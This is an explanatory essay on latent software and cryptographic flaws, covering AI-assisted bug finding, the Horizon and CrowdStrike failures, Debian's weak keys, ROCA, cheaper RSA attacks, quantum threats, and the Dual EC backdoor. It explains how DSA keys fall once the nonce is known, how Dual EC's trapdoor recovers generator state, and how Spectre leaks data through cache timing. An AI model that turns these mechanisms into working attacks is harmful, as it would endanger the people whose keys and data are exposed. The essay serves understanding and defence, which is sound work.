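Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this idea as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work one out from the patch.

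In this game, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender and can hurt, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. The defender benefits from having the better model while the attacker has only the old one. Landolt and colleagues give a real example of such a head start, in which Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before the model's public release. Their numerical results are less solid than their general argument, because they estimated each side's abilities by questioning a panel of language models. A head start also helps only the defenders who receive it and finish in time.

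### Burning out the old flaws

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, expects a chaotic period followed by safer software. Interviewed for Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) after AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, he compares the process to a forest fire in which "you burn out all the old stuff" and more secure growth replaces it. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that may be "tumultuous".

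Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, found little support for the idea that undiscovered vulnerabilities are few enough to find and fix them all. Spring argues from the theory of computing and recommends concentrating on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) goes further, arguing that vulnerabilities are infinite in number, but adds that people still have to discover them and that attackers have used fewer than 6%. An attacker's chances depend more on how many flaws available tools can find than on the theoretical total.

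New code also introduces more flaws as old ones are fixed, which happened in Android. Java4Shell, another serious flaw disclosed in November 2026, dates only from January 2023, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*.

Extending Anderson's example shows how the old flaws could run out without ending the danger. Suppose AI lets both Brian and Paddy do a thousand times as much testing. Brian still does 10,000 times as much as Paddy, so Paddy finds about 100 of the million bugs before Brian does, the same number as without AI. Those 100 finds would have taken centuries without AI, but with it nearly all of them happen within a few months, while Brian clears almost all the other bugs.

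Next, suppose programmers add 10,000 new bugs a year. The number of remaining bugs settles at about 1,000 instead of a million, but Paddy still finds about one bug a year before Brian does, as he did before AI. Brian now finds the same bug about five weeks later, on average, instead of a century later. If only Brian had the extra testing time, Paddy would find a bug first about once in a thousand years.

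The example favors Brian too much, because it assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, that every fix works and that everyone installs it immediately. It still shows why removing old flaws is not enough if new ones keep appearing and attackers have the same tools. Daniel and Anthropic both expect developers to use AI to check new code before releasing it. A flaw removed then never reaches users, so attackers can't learn about it from an announcement and nobody has to install a patch.

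## How dependence and delegated authority enlarge the harm

If developers miss a flaw before release, the faulty lines may stay exactly as they were for twenty years while the damage they could do keeps growing, because people build on the component and give it more to do. Four things can change in that time:

- **Reach** is the number of systems that include the component.
- **Authority** is what the component may do or decide. People delegate it, for example by giving a program administrator rights or by letting it have the last word on a fact.
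- **Exposure** is how long the flaw has been open, and to whom.
- **The cost of doing without** is what people lose if they switch the component off.

### One flaw in two places

A hypothetical small software library checks login tickets, each of which carries a name and the issuer's signature. If the signature is missing, the library skips the check and accepts the ticket, so anyone who knows this can log in as anyone else. A hobbyist uses the library in year one in a program for booking a chess club's meeting room, and by year twenty it is part of a national login service through which people file taxes and read their medical records.

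A rough formula shows how the four factors combine:

expected harm = *N* × [*h*(1 − e^(−*at*)) + the smaller of *cd* and *h*(1 − e^(−*bd*))]

Here *N* is the number of systems (reach), *h* is the damage from a break-in (authority), and *t* is the number of years the flaw has been open (exposure). While few people know of the flaw, attackers break in at a rate of *a* per year. After somebody publishes the flaw, a fix takes *d* days. The operator can shut the system down for those days, at a cost of *c* per day, or keep it running and face attacks at a much higher rate, *b* per day. The formula assumes that the operator picks the cheaper option.

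Suppose *a* is 1% a year, *b* is 10% a day and the fix takes a week. The chess club's system has been open for a year, a break-in would do £1,000 of damage, and a shutdown costs £1 a day.

| Change from the chess club | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | £17 |
| 10,000 clubs use the library | £170,000 |
| The flaw has been open for 20 years | £188 |
| A shutdown costs £10 million a day | £513 |
| A break-in does £1 billion of damage | £10 million |
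| The last three changes together (the national login service) | £251 million |

The amounts are invented, but they show that the factors multiply. Nineteen more years of exposure add £171 to the expected harm at the chess club and £171 million at the national service. The cost of a shutdown matters little unless a break-in would be serious. If a shutdown cost more than about £72 million a day, the national service would do better to stay open, even with a flaw that every attacker knew about.

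The formula probably understates the risk to the national service, because attackers try harder when there is more to steal. It also counts only future break-ins, although an encryption flaw can expose messages that someone copied years earlier.

### How dependence forms

People rarely choose the software components they depend on. Some pizza shop owners, for example, depended on OpenSSL because it was in the cash registers they had chosen. In 2021 Google engineers studied the Java packages affected by Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library called Log4j, and found that more than 80% depended on Log4j through at least one other component. Each maintainer in such a chain may have to wait for the component below to be fixed before fixing their own.

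A component can become hard to do without even if it has almost no authority. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. Left-pad was eleven lines long and added characters to the start of a piece of text. Developers around the world couldn't build their programs, because large projects included left-pad indirectly. The company behind npm restored it the same day.

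Users also come to depend on mistakes. The programmer Joel Spolsky told a story in 2000 about the game SimCity, which kept reading memory after returning it to the operating system. The game happened to run on older versions of Windows anyway, but it crashed on test versions of Windows 95. Because customers expected their old programs to work, Microsoft's developers added code to Windows that recognized SimCity and delayed reusing the memory.

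Security fixes can break things in the same way. A stricter check may reject a message that a customer's program has always sent, so companies test patches before installing them. Michael Daniel told Khaleej Times that most businesses used to have essentially no tolerance for breaking anything, but that attacks now follow disclosure within hours or days, which leaves too little time for such thorough testing. He weighs a 1% risk that a patch breaks something against an attack that costs $50 million. If the breakage would cost $20 million, installing the patch untested has an expected cost of $200,000. Testing first is then worse if the delay raises the chance of an attack by more than 0.4 percentage points.

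Meanwhile, the alternatives decay, because a fallback costs money every year but is useful only when the main system fails, which makes it easy to cut. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation was reliable, and brought the lessons back in 2015 partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Daniel similarly argues that the risk of old software is a real cost that doesn't appear in a company's accounts until something goes wrong.

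### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

One of Collingridge's examples is leaded petrol. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Carmakers then designed engines that needed the better fuel, and refineries invested in producing it, so removing the lead later meant changing the engines and the refineries too. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended making choices that are easy to reverse, monitoring closely for mistakes, and keeping alternatives available.

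The leaded petrol case also supports an objection to Collingridge's dilemma. Public health experts warned about the lead in 1925, when drivers had hardly begun to depend on it. Society knew enough to justify caution, but the people who could have acted had reasons not to. Late control can also succeed. Countries phased out leaded petrol, although the last did so only in 2021, almost a century after the warning. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Collingridge had said that late control was difficult and often impossible, so these successes count against the strongest reading of the dilemma.

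Latent flaws fit Collingridge's dilemma only partly. Collingridge was writing about social effects, which may not exist until millions of people use a technology. A coding mistake exists from the first day, and a thorough search could find it then. But nobody can foresee how much will come to depend on the code, so there is little reason to pay for a thorough search of, say, a chess club's booking program. Cheap AI searches weaken this half of the dilemma. They help less with the other half, because replacing an entrenched system is expensive even when its flaws are known.

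### Horizon

The Post Office Horizon scandal began with software that the Post Office treated as the authority on how much money a branch should have. The Post Office started installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in British branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. If Horizon showed more money than they had in the till, the Post Office generally required them to make up the difference.

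A bug at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how software could create such a debt. In 2015 a subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond, so the subpostmaster pressed the key several more times. Horizon recorded £8,000 for each press, or £32,000 in total, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then checked its records and found 112 similar events over about five years.

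Subpostmasters who could not explain a shortfall could pay it themselves or sign accounts they knew were wrong, which is a crime. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, so in many cases the organization that claimed the money also investigated the suspect and took the case to court. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports a public inquiry's estimate that courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

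The law helped the Post Office. Until 2000, section 69 of a 1984 act barred computer-generated statements from evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected them. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

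A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that the software worked. In *The presumption that computers are reliable*, Mason describes this threshold as low in principle, but in practice the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's records. Computer Weekly points out that defendants had to show what was wrong without access to the system, while the Post Office had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

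Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could probably have met the same standard. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, a 2024 law review article, concentrates on disclosure, the prosecution's duty to share evidence that might help the defense, and on deterring people from concealing such evidence. Full disclosure of Horizon's known errors might have prevented many convictions even with the presumption in place. But a defendant has to know enough about a system to ask for the right records, and disclosure can't reveal a flaw that the supplier hasn't found.

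### When a warning counts as proof of guilt

When the cash in a till does not match the figure on the screen, somebody took money, somebody made a mistake, or the software is wrong. Suppose that in one year thieves cause 50 shortfalls and bugs cause another 50. With no other evidence, each accused subpostmaster has an even chance of being innocent. If investigators and courts assume that the software works, they will blame people for all 100. The records will then list 100 dishonest subpostmasters and no software faults, which makes the next defendant's complaint about the software even harder to believe.

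Horizon's authority disabled the check that would have exposed its flaws. It also made the system's clean record worthless, because failures were recorded as something else. The check began to work again when subpostmasters compared their experiences. Alan Bates started campaigning about 23 years ago, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a journalist's blog post. In 2019 Bates and 554 others won in the High Court, which found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

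Some insiders knew about Horizon's flaws. In the first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the inquiry, found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs, that some senior Post Office people knew the original version could make errors, and that others there should have known. The volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. It reports that 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and finds a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 deaths by suicide.

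The other five volumes cover who did what and when. On July 8, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they would appear together and were still "some months away", partly because the people he criticizes have a right to respond first. The police are waiting for the volumes before recommending charges.

Correcting the harm has been slow and expensive. By September 30, 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. The Post Office still runs a later version of Horizon, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) shows how hard the system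 is to replace.

### The presumption today

Courts still presume that computers work correctly, despite the scandal. In early 2025 the government asked for evidence about the presumption, intending to cover software that generates evidence, such as accounting systems, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyzer readings. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, they would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

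Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, expected after meeting the minister that the government would change the rules of criminal procedure instead. He welcomed this but called it absurd that the law would still treat computer evidence as reliable. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a system they had no proper access to, a problem that better court rules would have to solve.

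The main argument for keeping the presumption is that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a stricter rule might delay prosecutions. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Kidron replies that if computer evidence is going to be everywhere, it cannot remain above the law. Dependence on computer evidence makes the rule harder to change, but it also makes a mistake in the rule more harmful. There is some evidence that stricter rules are workable, since criminal courts still function in France and Germany. According to the minister's own summary, which Arbuthnot read out, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

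### CrowdStrike

Unlike Horizon, which had authority over what people believed, CrowdStrike's Falcon, the security program that failed on July 19, 2024, had authority over machines. Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel with the highest privileges and loads early when the computer starts. This helps it catch malicious programs that could hide from an ordinary security program or switch it off, but it also means that an error in Falcon can stop the whole machine.

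In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. According to the company's root cause analysis, published that August, the new type had 21 fields, but the code that supplied data for the rules provided only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because the rules CrowdStrike tested and released accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to look for the missing value.

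On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in field 21. Falcon tried to read that field, which was beyond the end of the list of values, and Windows crashed. The company's automatic validator had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, because Falcon loaded the file before anyone could replace it. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, and some also had to find recovery keys for encrypted disks. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

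No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the flaw. By that account, it was a latent defect, like Horizon's accounting bugs, rather than a vulnerability. The flaw affected a small share of the world's computers and exposure lasted only 78 minutes, but it caused global disruption because the software had extensive authority over machines that airlines and hospitals could not do without.

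CrowdStrike had also let trust replace some checks. According to its preliminary review, it released the July rules based on its testing in March, its confidence in the validator and the success of earlier rules of the same type. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but CrowdStrike sent the rule files to everyone at once. A trial on a few thousand machines would almost certainly have exposed the mistake.

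Both cases support the claim that authority removes checks, though in different ways. Horizon's authority kept people from recognizing its failures for years. Falcon's failure was obvious within minutes, but because of its privileges, nothing on the machine could contain the error. Companies that let AI agents act on their accounts and servers have to consider both problems.

### Monoculture and its critics

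CrowdStrike's failure revived an older argument about monoculture, the use of the same software on most computers. In September 2003, shortly after the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines around the world, Dan Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They compared computers that all run Windows to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They also argued that Microsoft tied its products together so that it was hard for customers to leave. They proposed, among other measures, that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in a critical industry.

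A trade association that included competitors of Microsoft published the paper. Geer's employer, a security company whose clients included Microsoft, parted ways with him almost immediately. Critics used the association's membership against the paper's argument, but neither fact affects whether the argument is right.

Diversity can make it less likely that every computer fails at once without reducing the expected loss. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every computer running it. If everyone uses the same system, the chance of losing every computer is 10%. If half of the computers run one system and half run another, and their flaws are independent, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of losing exactly half is 18%. The expected loss is 10% of the computers either way.

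Diversity therefore helps when losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. This is probably true of hospitals in one city, because if half of them still work, they can take the others' patients. But a company that needs both systems to complete a single task is worse off with diversity, since its chance of being stopped rises from 10% to 19%. It also has to hire people who can configure and patch both systems.

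*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that the crop comparison is misleading. Many attacks exploit badly configured machines, and a uniform system is easier to configure well. For attacks on flaws in the code, the paper recommends automated diversity, which makes copies of the same program differ in ways users never notice, such as how they arrange memory. An exploit that works on one copy may fail on another. Automated diversity would not have helped with Horizon's accounting errors or CrowdStrike's missing value, because every copy would still have made the same mistake. Diversity of operating systems did help in July 2024, when Macs and Linux machines running Falcon kept working because the faulty file was only for Windows.

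A shared component also lets one team fix a flaw for everyone, and one important library is easier to fund and scrutinize than ten obscure ones. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began paying for work on OpenSSL through the Linux Foundation. Separate copies of the same code can be the worst arrangement, because they share flaws, as in a monoculture, but each copy has to be fixed separately. FreeBSD, for example, kept a mistake that MIT had fixed years before.

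This is a good argument for sharing a well-maintained component, but it does not show that the maintenance will happen. OpenSSL had been essential for years before the money arrived. Fast central repair also requires delegated authority. CrowdStrike could withdraw the faulty file within 78 minutes because it had a direct channel to its customers' machines. It had sent the file through that same channel, and it could not use the channel to repair most of the crashed machines.

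## Flaws that undo past security

The computers that CrowdStrike crashed worked again once technicians deleted the faulty file. Flaws in encryption and digital signatures can do harm that later repairs can't undo, because they affect messages people sent and documents they signed before anyone knew of the flaws.

### What keys and signatures promise

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A medical record may need to stay private for fifty years, so the sender is trusting that nobody will break the encryption in that time, even with mathematics and computers that don't exist yet. Anyone who copies the encrypted record in transit can keep the copy and wait for a way to decrypt it. If a flaw is later found, the maintainers can fix the software and users can change their keys, but neither step protects the old copy.

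A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a bank transfers money because of a forged signature, replacing the weak key prevents new forgeries but doesn't reverse the transfer. Genuine signatures made with the old key also remain in doubt, because a forger who has the private key can put any date on a document. An independent timestamp helps by showing that a signature existed before anyone knew how to forge it, as long as the timestamp's own signature is still sound.

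### Debian's short list of keys

A program that makes keys needs a source of randomness, or attackers can guess the keys. In May 2006 a Debian developer removed two lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL because a debugging tool had produced warnings about them. The developer had first asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, where a member of the OpenSSL team favored removing them if that helped with debugging. One of the two lines mixed in nearly all of the randomness. Without it, the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program, normally between 1 and 32,767.

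Debian and its offshoot Ubuntu could therefore make only 32,767 different keys for each key type, key length and kind of processor. Breaking a properly generated 2048-bit key for RSA, the best-known public-key method, takes about 2¹¹² steps, a 34-digit number. Debian announced the flaw on May 13, 2008. Soon afterward, the security researcher H. D. Moore generated every possible 2048-bit RSA key for ordinary PCs in about two hours on 31 processor cores. An attacker with the list could look up a public key to find its private key.

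Many websites at the time had the visitor's browser choose a secret for each session and send it encrypted with the site's public key. If that key was weak, anyone who had recorded the traffic could now read every recorded session since the site created the key.

The flaw also ruined some keys that people had made properly on other machines. DSA, a common signature method, uses a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. They are linked to the private key *x* and a digest *h* of the file by this formula, in which all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime:

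*s* = (*h* + *x* × *r*) / *k*

Anyone who knows *k* can solve for the private key:

*x* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Each DSA signature uses a secret random number, *k*, and anyone who learns *k* can compute the private key from the signature. On affected Debian computers, *k* came from the broken random number generator, so an attacker could try the few likely values and check each resulting private key against the public key. Signing once on such a computer could therefore expose even a strong DSA key. Debian told users to treat every DSA key used that way as compromised.

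The patch made new keys random again but did not replace the weak ones already in use. Five researchers, including Rescorla, scanned more than 50,000 secure web servers every day. Four days after the announcement, they found 751 with weak keys, and 30% of those still had them almost six months later. In 2024 the journalist Hanno Böck found that hundreds of domains were still signing email with keys from Debian's list.

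### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product (split it back into the primes) gets the private key. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip. In 2012 the German chipmaker Infineon introduced a faster method in the library that makes keys inside its smart cards and security chips. The library used only primes of this form:

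*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

For a 2048-bit key, *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, and the chip picks *k* and *a* at random. Generating an ordinary prime for a key of this size takes about a thousand random bits, but here *k* supplies only about 53 and *a* about 255.

The weakness lay in the pattern, since even 308 random bits are far too many to guess. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners worked out the pattern from the keys Infineon's library produced, without seeing its private code. They then used a 1996 technique by Don Coppersmith that recovers a whole prime from partial information about it, and named the flaw ROCA, for "return of Coppersmith's attack". The attack took at most about 21 billion attempts at roughly a fifth of a second each, or 141 years on one processor core. Renting enough computers would have cost $20,000 to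 $40,000 per key. Certifiers had approved the library under the Common Criteria.

Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the flawed chips since October 2014. Estonians use the cards to log in to public services and to make signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. The researchers warned the government on August 30, 2017. Breaking every card would have cost at least $15 billion, but a foreign state could easily have afforded to break one minister's card. An attacker needs the public key to break a card, so the government closed its public directory of keys. It kept the cards in use, including for online voting in the October local elections. It suspended the old certificates on the night of November 3, after the researchers had published their method.

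The flaw affected only RSA, so cardholders could switch to another kind of key on the same chip. The update replaced the old private key, so cardholders first had to decrypt any files that required it. An attacker with copies of those files could still try to decrypt them after the update.

Signed Estonian documents normally include a confirmation of when they were signed, which helps to tell an old signature from a later forgery. This confirmation would not expose forgeries made in 2016 by someone who had secretly discovered the flaw, because they would carry genuine times from that year. No such forgery is known.

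### Cheaper attacks on old RSA keys

Even properly made RSA keys weaken as computers and factoring methods improve. Many websites used 1024-bit RSA keys until certificate authorities stopped issuing certificates for them at the end of 2013. Encrypted traffic recorded in those years gets easier to decrypt as factoring improves.

The public record for factoring numbers of this kind stood at 829 bits for six years. Setting that record took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost at about $414,000. Lu used a known algorithm, but AI coding agents helped adapt it to graphics chips, which made its most expensive stage roughly ten times cheaper.

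Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. The work took about ten days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Weis said many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

Researchers in San Diego and France then showed that an attacker may not need to factor the key at all. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies its private key to any number it receives. After enough queries and a long computation, the attacker can forge signatures without further access and without ever learning the private key. Cutting off access later doesn't help, so the owner has to replace the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the approximate number of steps:

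| Length of RSA key | Factoring the key | Forging signatures after such access |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2048 bits | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
| 3072 bits | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4096 bits | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

The team carried out the attack on a 1024-bit key using about 1,380 core-years of computing, while factoring the key would take at least 500,000, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Most systems are safe from this version because they add padding, a fixed pattern of extra data, before signing. One exception is Privacy Pass, which lets people prove to a website that they are genuine visitors without identifying themselves. An attacker would need about 2⁴³ of its tokens before being able to forge more, roughly as many as the internet company Cloudflare handles in a day. The researchers used neither AI nor graphics chips, and one of them,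 Nadia Heninger, expected both to make the attack cheaper to run.

In November Google DeepMind announced two results by AI agents working with cryptographers. The agents proved that padding gives no protection against this kind of forgery if the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that their algorithm improved on the best known attack on 1024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. They also found a better way to factor many keys of the same length together, which cuts the effort needed for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30. Someone with an archive of old recordings would have many such keys to break, so the second result probably matters more for past secrets. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

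### Recording now, decrypting later

A large quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of particles, could factor 2048-bit keys as well, and it could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses a different mathematical problem and shorter keys. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2048-bit RSA key in under a week. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that earlier estimates were around 20 million qubits. Machines in 2025 had about a thousand at most.

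Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when such a machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca summed up the problem with three numbers. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will come out too early if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 30 years, the hospital needs four years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. A record sent just before the change should stay private until year 34, but a spy who recorded the transmission can read it from year 12. Finishing the change two years earlier would protect the records sent in those two years, but not those sent earlier.

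Many systems now make a temporary key for each conversation and then delete it, which is called forward secrecy. A thief who later steals the server's long-term key, as Heartbleed allowed, still can't read conversations recorded earlier. Forward secrecy gives less protection against a mathematical break, because the recordings include the public values the two computers used to derive each temporary key. The attacker can still recover the keys, but has to do so separately for each conversation.

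In June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* shortened the US government's timetable for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The previous federal deadline was 2035, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

| Deadline | US requirement for quantum-resistant methods |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems |
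| December 31, 2030 | Key establishment in the most important civilian federal systems; contractors, under a rule still to be proposed |
| December 31, 2031 | Digital signatures in the same federal systems |

Key establishment, in which two computers agree on a key for a conversation, comes before signatures in the post-quantum transition. A spy can record a conversation in 2026 and decrypt it with a computer built in 2040, but that computer can't be used to forge a signature in 2026. The exception is signature keys built into hardware, which the National Security Agency (NSA) wants replaced early because owners may be unable to update them after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

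The dates may move again. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on December 3 the US standards agency NIST promised a faster schedule for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates. Cloudflare says 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

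NIST's statement came a day after US agencies revealed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the methods and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, suspects from the wording of the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves. Without the details, people can't tell which of their old messages are at risk.

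The replacements could have latent flaws too. Two of NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind them, found by its Claude models. The attack would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards, but Anthropic has less long-term confidence in this family of lattices than before.

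A group of cryptographers who reviewed the attack recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve would protect traffic recorded today even if someone broke ML-KEM next year. But once a quantum computer can break the curve, that traffic depends on ML-KEM alone. This may be why the group also wants NIST to standardize methods based on other mathematics (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*).

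### The NIST curves and Dual EC

P-256, the most widely used 256-bit curve, had already been under suspicion for years for a different reason. Everyone who uses it relies on the same published constants. When NIST adopted P-256 and several related curves in 2000, each curve's constants had been computed by hashing a number called a seed (scrambling it in a fixed, one-way process). This was supposed to show that nobody had picked the constants to suit themselves, but the NSA supplied the seeds and never explained how it chose them.

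*How to manipulate curve standards*, a 2015 paper, analyzes how someone writing a standard could cheat under such rules. If the NSA had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, it could have tried about a billion seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had said the seeds came from a joke phrase, but nobody could reproduce them.

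In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model compared the seeds with the output of typical random number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which is characteristic of a common generator called lrand48. The model then ran the generator backward and found that each run had started from the computer's clock. According to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, the run for P-256 began on August 16, 1997, and the NSA used candidate 1,842, the first to give a valid curve.

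This leaves much less room for cheating. The NSA could still have tried many starting times and kept a convenient one, but the recovered times all fall between May 1997 and April 1998, and a year has only about 32 million seconds. Such a search would probably have failed unless the weakness affected at least one curve in tens of millions, and each attempt could have required testing hundreds of candidates on 1997 computers. A few details remain unexplained, including the seed of one lesser-known curve. The discovery also doesn't prove that P-256 is strong. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, it is weak, though not by design.

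People had good reason to be suspicious, because another standard that the NSA helped to write almost certainly did contain a backdoor. NIST published Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator, in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret state *s*:

output = the *x*-coordinate of *s* × *Q*, without its top 16 bits

next state = the *x*-coordinate of *s* × *P*

Someone who chooses the points so that *P* = *d* × *Q*, and keeps *d*, can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover *s* × *Q*. Multiplying that by *d* gives *s* × *P*, and therefore the next state and every later output. Without *d*, finding *s* × *P* is as hard as breaking the curve. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted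 the weakness.

Chia's *Trusting the Curve* (2026) calls Dual EC a confirmed backdoor. The public evidence is slightly weaker, since the NSA has never admitted to having *d*, but the method of attack is certain. Critics of P-256, by contrast, had to assume a kind of weak curve that nobody had found.

Withdrawing Dual EC did not protect traffic that had already been recorded. Connections often send some random numbers unencrypted at the start and use later ones to make keys, so anyone who knows *d* may be able to decrypt traffic from years earlier. An intruder can also take over a backdoor. In 2012 somebody altered the code of Juniper Networks firewalls so that they used a different *Q*, presumably one for which the intruder knew *d*. Juniper discovered this only in 2015.

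### Chips already sold

Software makers could remove Dual EC with an update, but nobody can change the circuits of a chip inside a customer's computer. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, result from the way modern processors save time. When a program has to check whether something is allowed, the processor predicts the answer and continues without waiting. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime stays in a small, fast memory called the cache.

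An attacker can use this to read a secret. During the guess, the processor reads a secret byte and uses it to decide which of 256 places in memory to fetch. It then discards the byte, but the attacker can work out its value by timing a read of each place, because the one already fetched is the fastest to read.

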